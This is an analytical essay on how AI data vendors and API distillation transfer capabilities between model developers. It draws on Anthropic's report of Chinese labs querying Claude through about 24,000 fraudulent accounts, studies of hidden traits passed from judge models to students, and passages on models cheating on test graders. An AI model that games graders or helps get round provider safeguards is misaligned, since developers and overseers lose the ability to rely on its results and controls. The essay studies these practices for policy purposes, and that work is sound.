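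In one mechanism, judges gave higher scores to invented words whose letters overlapped with the name of their animal. The effects were small. A shift of the size Kim and Choi use as an illustration makes one animal's name about 7% more likely relative to the other's. The animal also influenced scores from judges in the other model family, but those judges favoured different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer to the student.

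Both experiments scored text by its exact probability under the judge, which gives more detailed information than a commercial judge that marks a few criteria as met or not met. They also used small models, and where transfer occurred, the judge and student shared a base model. For a rival that trains its own base model, a judge's ordinary biases are probably a greater risk than its hidden traits. Transfer of hidden traits seems more likely when the vendor and buyer start from the same open model, or when a vendor sells GPT-written solutions back to OpenAI.

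### Finding out who wrote a solution

A buyer who wants to know whether Claude wrote a solution can start by checking its date. Xiaomi took some of its programming tasks from public repositories, where the reference solution is a change that somebody had already submitted. If a project accepted the leap-day repair in 2018, no modern language model wrote it. A model may still have written other parts of the task, because when the original description was inadequate, Xiaomi had a language model write a new one from the solution.

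For new solutions, the buyer could ask the vendor for drafts, editing histories and records of payments to model providers. A history that shows an expert trying two approaches over an afternoon is better evidence of human work than a finished file that appears all at once. But the vendor's records may be incomplete, because a contractor can copy an answer from a model through a private account. A label such as "gold trajectory" doesn't show who produced a solution, because Barber and Denain define the term as an example that a person has verified, not necessarily one that a person wrote.

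The buyer can also examine the solution itself, by having Claude solve the same task several times and comparing the results with it. A close match over a long trace, with the same order of steps and the same phrases, would be strong evidence that Claude wrote the solution, but a match on a three-line repair would mean almost nothing, since most competent programmers would write something similar. Passing the tests is no evidence of who wrote it. A contractor can also remove much of the similarity that a comparison relies on by rewriting the comments and renaming the variables.

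*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying a hidden trait that a teacher model has passed to a student, without knowing the trait in advance. The researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even if it worked on every model, a buyer who found a trait such as a fondness for owls would not learn from it which company's model had written the data.

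Statistical checks are more useful for a whole batch than for a single solution. Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 solutions, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. It flags 180 solutions correctly and 40 incorrectly, so an accusation against any one contractor would be wrong 18% of the time. The buyer can still estimate the share m of machine-written work from the share f that the detector flags:

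m = (f − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

With 22% flagged, this gives the correct answer of 20%. The error rates here are invented. A real buyer would have to measure them on solutions of known origin, and again whenever contractors switched to a new model, because a detector that recognises one model's output may miss the next one's.

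## How one developer's requirements reach another

A vendor can also carry one client's knowledge to the next without using a language model. Suppose a leading developer orders 1,000 software repair tasks like the leap-day one and sends back 400 because they are faulty. Some graders accept a program that handles only the date in the test, some repositories still contain the fix in a later change, and some prompts leave out a requirement. The vendor's engineers repair the tasks and write a checklist of these faults. When a trailing developer orders 1,000 similar tasks a month later, the engineers use the checklist from the start, and only 100 are faulty.

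The trailing developer saves money by training on fewer faulty tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training would waste $960,000 on 400 faulty tasks but $240,000 on 100. These task counts are invented. Faulty tasks can also harm the model itself. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement-learning researcher at Google, who says that researchers don't want broken environments "because they will make our models worse".

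### What a client teaches its vendor

Developers order tasks repeatedly. According to Dagher, they run experiments, find what their model still can't do, and come back for new simulated workplaces or better grading. Each order therefore reveals an experimental result. If a developer requests 500 more tasks about dates and time zones, the vendor learns that the developer's model still fails at them and that the developer expects practice to help.

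A vendor can also get some idea from repeat orders of which earlier purchases worked. According to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They run ablations, training a model with and without a supplier's data and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. The vendor may never see the results of an ablation, but if the client then triples its order for one kind of task and drops another, the vendor can make a good guess at them.

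Sometimes the teaching is more direct, as when Anthropic advises a new vendor on how to build environments.

Vendors also learn from their own experiments. EconoTimes describes a guide, published by Mercor in September 2026, about training Qwen3.5-397B, a large Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The guide doesn't mention Alibaba buying anything. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Because Mercor can find out what works by training a model itself, it is harder to tell whether a given method came from a client.

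### What a contract can protect

A contract can protect the tasks themselves fairly well. If a leading developer has exclusive rights to the billing task, the same repository and tests in a rival's training data would be strong evidence of a breach, although the developer would still have to learn that the rival had them. A confidentiality clause can also cover a written specification, such as a list of target skills with a desired pass rate for each.

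An engineer's sense of what works is much harder to protect. An engineer who has watched models cheat on a test with only one date will use two dates in the next test, whoever the client is. To object, the first client would have to show that the idea was confidential and that the engineer learned it on that project. But any competent tester or another client might have thought of it too.

A vendor can separate its clients' projects, as Mercor does for its most important customers. This should keep one client's documents away from people working for another, but lessons from one project can still reach others if the teams share managers or software. For example, a vendor that has written a program to search a repository's history for leaked answers has good reason to run it on every client's tasks.

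American law apparently adds little protection when a vendor's next client is Chinese. The Justice Department restricts the sale of Americans' personal data to China, but Dagher points out that its rule explicitly excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A leading developer must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

### Repackaging and the Chinese buyers

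The claim that vendors repackage work developed for American clients comes largely from the Forbes investigation of August 2026, and later accounts vary in how strongly they state it. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese developers spend testing ways to train their models. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk goes further, saying that vendors build up their production methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and then use them to make a standard package, so that a Chinese buyer "skips months of trial and error". It gives no source for this.

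Later in the same article, Roko's Basilisk describes a ready-made dataset as "built for one lab and then resold". This is different from using an old method to make a new dataset, which is ordinary business. Reselling a dataset that a client commissioned would break the contract if the client had bought exclusive rights, but could be legitimate otherwise. ChinaTalk's finding that vendors may adapt or reuse environments is compatible with both practices. None of these accounts traces a package sold to a Chinese developer back to a specific American project.

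The accusation against Mercor is similarly ambiguous. According to the headline of Куликова's article, critics accused the company of selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China, but the article opens with a dispute over selling China training data in general. Only the accusation in the headline would suggest that Mercor had handed over something that belonged to a client.

Even a newly made package can carry a client's decisions. The rubric for the note about rejected invoices gave more weight to instructions to customers than to style. A leading developer might have spent weeks comparing notes and arguing with experts before it settled on those weights. If the vendor reuses them in a rubric for another client, that client's model trains on the first developer's decisions, though nobody at the client knows the reasons for them. Roko's Basilisk describes such grading rules and the choice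 of problems as the valuable part of the data. This is plausible for subjects such as accounting, where professionals disagree about what good work looks like.

The choice of problems may matter less than the newsletter suggests, at least for the largest buyers. Tencent had already chosen the subjects for its request in Seoul, including finance and cybersecurity, so it did not need a vendor to suggest them. A vendor's experience would be more useful for details such as which finance tasks are hard enough and how to grade them. Information can also flow the other way, since every vendor that read the request learned something about Tencent's plans.

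However, a request for an environment does not show that the developer bought it. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have harmful uses, but said its investigation did not establish that the reported sales covered either subject. It also cautioned that training a model on coding does not necessarily make it good at cyberattacks.

### Why Google left Scale AI

Developers take this risk seriously. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI lab. Google was then Scale's largest customer. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave because Meta's rivals feared that strategic and technical information would leak.

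OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but its departure is weaker evidence because it told Bloomberg that it had been winding down the work for months before the deal. Some customers may also have left because they were dissatisfied with Scale's data. The news site Moneyoval reports that Meta's own TBD Lab increasingly used Surge and Mercor to seek better data, despite Meta's investment in Scale.

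Google's plan is evidence of what a large buyer feared, not evidence that Scale ever passed Google's information to Meta. It also concerned a rival that owned part of the vendor, which is a more obvious danger than vendor staff remembering an earlier project. Buteau concludes that neutrality has become part of what a vendor sells. However, a neutral vendor can promise only that no competitor will see a client's orders, not that its engineers won't use what they learned from one client when they work for the next.

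Chinese developers may soon face the same choice as Google. 虎嗅 reports that the start-up UniPat was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was reportedly leading the investment, with Tencent taking part. If the deal goes ahead on those terms, any other developer that orders from UniPat will give its requirements to a company partly owned by two of that developer's competitors.

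### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to ChinaTalk, the group said the data included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. It was allegedly on offer for $1 million, without exclusive rights. ChinaTalk compares this price with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor was then paying its contractors.

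Neither figure is much help in judging what a rival developer could have learned. An hour of compressed video takes up roughly a gigabyte, so 4,000 hours of interviews would account for all four terabytes, while 100,000 rubrics of 10 kilobytes each would fill only one gigabyte. The total would look the same whether the stolen files contained every rubric Mercor ever wrote or none. The low price might mean that the thieves had little of value to developers, or that they hoped to sell the same files many times.

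Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. ChinaTalk says the reported reason was concern that the attackers had obtained secrets about how developers build their models. The pause does not establish that the attackers took training tasks or project instructions, and ChinaTalk says nobody outside knows what leaked. Seven months later, 虎嗅 reported the loss of four terabytes as fact, although the figure started as the thieves' claim.

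The pause lasted for months. Citing Wired, 茄子 wrote in late July that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor, and described the incident as a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through software or services it depends on. Dina (2026) says in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach cost Mercor Meta's business, but the pause could still end. Current and former workers had to worry about the exposure of their personal details, and 虎嗅 reports a class action.

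Mercor's other customers evidently kept buying. Its revenue was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, even though the breach came midway through those six months. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic received assurances that their projects were safe. They may also have had no better vendor to turn to. Dagher argues that the leading vendors' accumulated experience makes switching too costly.

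A vendor that sells a standard package to a Chinese developer chooses what goes into it and can leave out its other clients' instructions. By contrast, the attackers who breached Mercor might have obtained the specifications of several leading developers at once, if Mercor kept them on the systems the attackers reached. The breach is therefore poor evidence of what vendors normally pass on, but it shows why clients worry about one firm holding so much knowledge. ChinaTalk also speculates that more sophisticated attackers might be after Mercor's data.

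### People who change projects

People who work for a vendor can also carry knowledge elsewhere. Dagher says a few firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors. Most of these contractors probably learn little that would help a rival developer. An accountant hired to write grading criteria, for example, already knows accounting, sees only a few of the client's tasks, and may not know who the client is. But the accountant does learn to write criteria that a model judge applies consistently, which is useful on the next project, whether for the same vendor or another.

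Project managers and quality reviewers see much more. A reviewer who has worked for two developers knows which of them rejects tasks that the other accepts, and may have an opinion about which is right. California, where Mercor is based, does not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. An employer there can forbid a departing reviewer from taking documents or revealing secrets, but not from using ordinary professional judgement in a new job.

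Researchers also move from developers to vendors. In November 2026, Foody announced that Jason Wei would leave Meta's TBD Lab to become Mercor's chief scientist, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor*. Wei was first author on the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. He worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, then spent about a year at Meta.

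Nothing in the report suggests that Wei has shared any employer's confidential information or intends to. Researchers often move straight from one developer to another, as Wei had done before, and they take their experience with them. At Meta, a researcher's good sense of which tasks are worth training on mostly helps Meta's models, but at Mercor it could improve tasks for every client.

Vendors may soon have many more of those clients. Wei said that data would shape the future as more companies train their own models. According to 茄子, Mercor told investors that by 2028 it expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from developers of general-purpose models. It already lists the bank Citi among its customers.

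China has a similar case. 虎嗅 reports that UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, trained models and made training material for Alibaba's Qwen team and led a fair amount of that work, although another report called Li an intern. If 虎嗅 is right, UniPat, which is less than a year old, started with a good idea of what a large developer needs from its data.

### How long the knowledge stays useful

This transfer may matter little if the knowledge soon goes out of date. A specification written in January describes a leading model's weaknesses at that time. By July, the developer may have trained them away and moved on to harder tasks.

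Old knowledge may still be just what a trailing developer needs. If its model is six months behind the leader's, in July it will have roughly the weaknesses the leader's model had in January, and the vendor already knows how to build and grade tasks for them.

The same delay gives everyone else time to learn about the discovery. If it becomes public after three months, through a paper, a benchmark or the behaviour of the leading developer's products, a rival six months behind can learn it from those sources before needing it. If it would otherwise stay private for a year, a vendor could let that rival use it six months earlier. The objection is therefore strongest for knowledge that becomes public quickly.

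Competitors can probably infer the choice of subjects from public information, since developers advertise their scores on coding and office work and anyone can see what their products do well. Desired pass rates aren't very secret either, as Barber and Denain's interviewees discussed them openly. Some knowledge about faulty graders also becomes public. CMLKevin and Sun link to published audits of a terminal benchmark and of Xiaomi's tasks, and they plan to publish regular reports on how models cheat in reinforcement-learning environments. Mercor also discloses some of its methods in its guide.

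Public benchmarks are a less reliable guide to quality. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after checking 138 problems and finding serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. A developer that modeled its own tasks on the benchmark could still have copied its faults. Everyone, including OpenAI's competitors, could then learn from the audit which faults to look for.

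Managing quality at scale is harder to learn from a paper. One practitioner, whom Dagher quotes from Epoch AI's interviews, calls it the industry's main bottleneck and says finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A vendor's skill at this is likely to stay useful longer than any list of target skills. But buying finished tasks doesn't give a developer this skill, so it has to go back to the vendor for the next batch unless it hires some of the vendor's people.

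Developers can also fail to use a method that is already public. CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese developers assign too few people to checking environments, because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and don't think the checks are worth slowing development down. Such a developer could gain a lot from a vendor that searches every repository for leaked answers. But it would mostly be paying for work it could have done itself, and the vendor could do that work without learning any secrets from a leading developer.

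## How the vendor route differs from copying through an API

A developer that wants some of a rival's capability can also query the rival's model directly and train on the answers. This gives it far more training material than a vendor's tasks do, and much sooner. But the rival has a record of every query and may notice the copying.

### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

The most detailed public account of direct distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

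| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating computers; understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were the most varied in purpose. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces worked examples for a student model to imitate.

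Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, some developers that query Claude in this way want it to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks in addition to answers. Creating such tasks is part of a vendor's job, so a developer with enough access to Claude can do that part itself.

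Anthropic attributed each campaign to its developer "with high confidence", using request records and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Such records can show who asked Claude for what, but not what MiniMax did with the answers or how much its model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the campaigns, because it presents them as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still making that case in July.

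Other American companies made similar accusations. Just Security counts disclosures by three American developers in February 2026, including OpenAI's statement about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China. In April the White House alleged industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The State Department then asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. This general denial does not address any of Anthropic's figures.

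In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied and called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

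### How much the copying helped

Lambert was much less impressed. In Interconnects on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, he called the likely effect "very mixed". He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He considered it extremely unlikely that the grading requests were meant for a live reinforcement-learning run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts.

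Lambert took Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, was about 20 billion tokens. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, although researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student worse.

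The total depends heavily on the average length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not give. The agencies described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Taken literally, that suggests an average closer to 1,000 tokens, which would put Anthropic's 16 million exchanges at 16 billion tokens. The agencies may have used "billions" loosely, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from slightly less than Olmo 3's data to about 20 times as much.

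Even the low figure could matter for a small model, since Qwen3.5-9B improved considerably in Xiaomi's experiment after imitating 27 billion tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax train much larger models that can already do more, so they probably gained less from each token. Lambert's conclusion that copying helped but wasn't crucial seems better supported than the agencies' description of it as the core of a strategy, unless the agencies have unpublished evidence.

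Copied answers cannot replace reinforcement learning, as Lambert also notes, because most of the computing in that training goes to the model's own attempts at tasks (rollouts). A developer might therefore combine the two routes, training its model first on Claude's answers and then on tasks bought from a vendor.

### The two routes side by side

| | Copying through an API | Vendor route |
|---|---|---|
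| What the rival gets | Answers, reasoning and judgements; sometimes tasks | Tasks and graders; sometimes solutions or a model judge; some of what the vendor learned from other clients |
| How much | Over 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account | Thousands of tasks; at most about one bit per pass-or-fail score, but far more if traces come with them |
| Cost | Perhaps 10 to 25 cents per exchange | Usually $200 to $2,000 per task |
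| Speed after a model's release | Within 24 hours in MiniMax's case | Probably weeks or months |
| Who does the copying | The rival's own staff | The vendor's staff and contractors, often with no intention of copying anything |
| Who can see it | The model's developer, in its own traffic | The vendor sees the queries and the sale; the model's developer sees only the queries |

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. The same money would buy 1,500 to 4,000 tasks at $1,000 each. Training costs extra in both cases, and it costs more with the tasks because the buyer's model has to attempt each one many times.

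Copying through an API is cheaper for a developer that mainly wants examples to imitate. A vendor charges more, but its price also covers experts and quality control, which a developer has to provide itself if it has Claude generate 10,000 tasks.

The speed of the vendor route is an estimate. A vendor's engineers can start using a new version of Claude on the day it appears, as MiniMax did, but they still have to build, check and sell the tasks, and the buyer has to train on them. This delay may matter little if the tasks contain only prompts and tests, since the experiments with weaker task authors suggest that last month's Claude may write them nearly as well as this month's. Having the newest model matters more when the tasks come with solutions to hard problems.

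A vendor may also pass on some of what it knows about other clients' priorities, which a rival cannot get from an API. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, says data companies gain this knowledge by working closely with developers during training.

A developer's choice between the routes may depend on money and data. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. According to the newsletter, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax copied Claude because they are independent companies, while Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent can use data from their other businesses. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the effort.

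The division is not clear-cut, because the September advisory named Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Moonshot and Z.ai were also buying environments from Surge. But if Interconnected is right about the motive, blocking access to Claude would make tasks from American vendors more attractive to the developers that can afford them.

### What the model's developer can see

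Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests because a single one usually appears harmless. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. Anthropic suspects distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The signs it lists are a huge volume of requests in a few areas, a repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is valuable for training a model.

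A vendor working on the leap-day task shows few of these signs. An engineer opens the billing program in Claude Code, asks for tests that cover leap years and century years, and corrects the results. The next task involves a different program and a different fault. Twenty engineers doing this all day would look much like engineers at any software company, and their employer would be paying under its own name from a permitted country.

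Measuring task difficulty looks more suspicious, because a vendor that runs Claude 16 times on each of 1,000 tasks makes 16,000 attempts, many nearly identical. If each attempt counts as one exchange, ten such batches would exceed the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But a company testing its own product on Claude or a university running a benchmark can produce the same pattern. Mercor spends more on running models than on its employees' salaries, so it may also be a very large customer, and Anthropic can hardly treat heavy spending by a known company as a sign of fraud.

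Anthropic also cannot tell from a vendor's queries who will buy the resulting task. If Claude writes a test for the billing task, the vendor can sell that task to OpenAI, Alibaba, or Anthropic itself, and the request to Claude looks the same in each case. According to Will Brown, vendors use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help make tasks that they sell to those two companies.

To trace Claude's work into a rival's model, an investigator would have to combine records of the query to Claude, the vendor's sale and the rival's training run. Anthropic has only the first, and the vendor usually has the first two. Examining the finished model would reveal little if it had trained only on its own attempts.

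Technical defences have mainly targeted direct copying. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts in October and added "preserved thinking", a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. This would not stop the engineer from getting the leap-day tests, because the engineer wants only the finished test file, which Claude Code is meant to produce.

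Anthropic has more influence over vendors as a customer than as a supplier. It could require them to disclose which models they used to fill its own orders. Learning about OpenAI's orders would be much harder, because OpenAI's contracts presumably require vendors to keep them confidential.

### What terms of service may forbid

Lambert writes in Interconnects that for years developers' terms have prohibited distilling their models for "competitive purposes". The security researcher Thomas Dullien, on the blog addxorrol, summarizes the usual rule as a ban on using a service "to generate training data for your competing LLM". The word "your" matters for vendors because they generally do not sell a language model of their own.

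Such a rule could forbid only customers from using the outputs to build their own competing model, or it might more broadly forbid any use of the outputs to develop a competing model, including by someone who buys them from the customer. The next table shows how both versions apply to a vendor that uses Claude and sells to a rival of Anthropic.

| What the vendor sells | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
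|---|---|---|
| Tasks with tests that Claude wrote | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Tasks with solutions that Claude wrote | Allowed | Forbidden if the buyer's model imitates them; unclear if they only check the grader |
| Tasks that people wrote and Claude only filtered | Allowed | Unclear |

Tests are a difficult case because they are ordinary software. The vendor could say that it used Claude to write a program and then sold the program, as thousands of Anthropic's customers do every day. The broad rule must have some limit, or a company could break it by selling OpenAI an accounting package written with Claude. But the leap-day tests exist to train a model, and a vendor that knows the customer's model competes with Claude would struggle to argue that a broad rule doesn't cover them.

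Solutions come closest to what the rule is evidently meant to prevent. If the rival fine-tunes its model on Claude's repair of the billing program, it is training on Claude's output as MiniMax did, except that it paid a vendor to collect that output. If the rival only uses the repair to check the tests, the rule may not apply. The vendor cannot know in advance how the buyer will use the repair.

In the filtering case, a lawyer might write an assignment and a rubric without help, and the vendor might keep the assignment because Claude succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts. The package contains nothing Claude wrote. The vendor has used Claude's outputs to decide what to sell, but a pass rate is a measurement, much like the benchmark scores developers publish about each other's models. A rule against this would also put much ordinary testing in doubt.

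Whichever version applies, it is part of a contract between Anthropic and the vendor. A buyer does not agree to that contract by purchasing a task, so Anthropic's claim would normally be against the vendor. Anthropic could close the vendor's account or perhaps sue for damages. A large vendor may also have negotiated its own contract with Anthropic, which could permit some of these uses or forbid them more clearly than the public terms do.

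In its February disclosure, Anthropic accused three developers but no data vendors. Lambert noted at the time that nobody had taken action against smaller model builders either, although academics and open-model groups had worried a lot about the terms in 2022 and 2023. Frontier labs have an additional reason not to act against vendors, because they depend on them for data. If Anthropic cut off Mercor's access to Claude, it might delay its own orders from Mercor. Foody has publicly advised Mercor's experts to use Claude or ChatGPT, which suggests that he does not expect Anthropic or OpenAI to object.

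### McCaul's demand and the bills in Congress

Politicians have paid more attention to the vendors' customers than to their tools. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the New York Post that data companies should have to choose between Chinese customers and American government contracts (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). The article, published on 30 August 2026, named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which responded to the newspaper.

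McCaul said that a company doing business with the government should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI. This is narrower than the general demand, because a vendor could comply and still keep any Chinese customer that is not on the Pentagon's list.

The threat may also be weak. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, cites Forbes reporting that Surge had won small contracts from the US Army and Air Force and that Mercor had obtained a government contract in July. AfterQuery reportedly earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese developers. A vendor with that much Chinese revenue would not give it up for a small army contract, though it might do so to protect its reputation with American developers. The choice would be easier for Mercor, which got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China.

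*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, treated the demand as a sign of weakness and emphasized how small that 2% is. The figure shows that Mercor can do without Chinese customers, but it is weak evidence of how useful the tasks are to those customers.

Several bills deal with related matters:

- Two senators introduced a bipartisan package of four bills in August, on export controls, tracking China's AI capabilities and protecting American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).
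- A bipartisan bill in October would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported.
- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, was still awaiting passage in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it.

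Hansen describes distillation as something a company does with false accounts. This definition fits the campaigns Anthropic reported but would exclude a vendor that pays for Claude openly. A law based on it could stop MiniMax from querying Claude but still let it buy tasks that Claude had written.

Vendors' sales have drawn attention in their own right since the summer. In October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered a report that called the sales a national security risk. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

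The two committees made 12 recommendations. Most of those listed in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) are about Chinese models in American companies, such as keeping them out of federal contract work and supporting an American alternative. The only recommendation about the vendors was that Congress examine the sales.

### What existing controls cover

American export controls on AI have focused on chips, though the government has approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200. Beijing wanted to help domestic chipmakers, so it then discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, according to Lawfare. Lambert thinks restricting chips would do far more than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent completely.

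Dagher's claim that "virtually no laws" govern vendors' dealings with Chinese developers is probably a little too strong. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means Americans need a licence to supply it with certain goods, software and technology. An environment consists largely of software, so an American vendor may already need a licence to send one to Zhipu. However, published software is generally exempt, and the rules for services such as grading answers are different.

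As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation, and Hansen was still calling for it to do so a month later.

Dagher's own proposal goes much further. The president would declare the supply of AI development services to China a national emergency, and the Justice Department would extend its rules on personal data to cover environments and expert-written reasoning. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what it wanted to train.

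The proposal exempts open-source environments and public datasets, partly to avoid conflict with constitutional free speech protections. A Chinese developer could therefore still download whatever Prime Intellect publishes.

Dagher expects enforcement to be manageable because vendors have only a few well-known customers, whereas an AI developer has millions. Existing law also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in such cases, which might lead some of the vendors' tens of thousands of contractors to report violations. These are good reasons to regulate vendors' sales instead of API queries. A customer could still buy through an intermediary, but Dagher argues that raising China's costs would be worthwhile even if some data got through.

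Such a rule would stop a vendor from selling a task to Alibaba, whether Claude wrote the task or a lawyer wrote all of it. Vendors could still use Claude to write tasks for American rivals such as OpenAI or Meta, so the rule would address competition from China but not the rest of the vendor route.

China may also restrict data exports. Dagher cites reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of their important training data abroad.

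### Dullien's objection

In June 2026, Dullien argued on addxorrol that the developers are presenting a weakness in their business as a moral wrong. If a leading developer's model solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, the developer has to pay for hundreds or thousands of rollouts to collect enough different solutions to train on. Once the improved model is on sale, competitors can get a good solution from it almost at once and skip most of the search the developer paid for.

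Dullien thinks the developers have few legal ways to prevent this. In his view, they have no rights in the text their models produce for customers, because copyright requires human creativity. They can set terms of service and close the accounts of customers who break them.

He then describes a business that he says would break no terms. It runs several companies' models on a set of programming problems, scores the attempts and keeps the results. It sells access to customers who want to judge the models' progress, and after a few months it publishes the successful attempts for free. Other developers then train their models on those attempts along with the rest of the internet.

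This business closely resembles an environment vendor, which also runs frontier models on its problems, scores the results and sells what it learns to several customers. If Dullien is right about the benchmark, a vendor that sells human-written tasks filtered by Claude should be safe too.

He is probably too confident about the sale of the results. He doesn't quote any developer's terms, and a broad rule could prohibit selling Claude's solutions to a company that the seller knows will train on them, even if the contract says they are for evaluation. His argument about publication is harder to answer. A developer that finds Claude's solutions on a public website has made no agreement with Anthropic about them, and the leading developers have argued that they may train on public text without a licence.

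Dullien also objects to the word "distillation", which he would reserve for training on a model's internal probabilities. He prefers "training on model output", since so many people now write with a model's help that almost any new text might count as model output. He says that by the developers' standard, the American company Cursor's fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi is distilled too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, makes the related point that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

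Anthropic had already set out its position in February. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors using it to acquire capabilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and says the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using a model to make biological weapons or attack computers. It also accuses the three companies of fraud and of evading its ban on Chinese customers. Cursor's use of Kimi differs in this respect because Moonshot released the model for others to build on.

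Only part of this applies to vendors. A vendor that pays for Claude under its own name commits no fraud, and it may honestly believe that the terms allow what it does. The concern about safeguards applies, but it would apply equally if the buyer had trained on tasks written entirely by people. The remaining complaint, about cost, is the one Dullien regards as an ordinary commercial problem.

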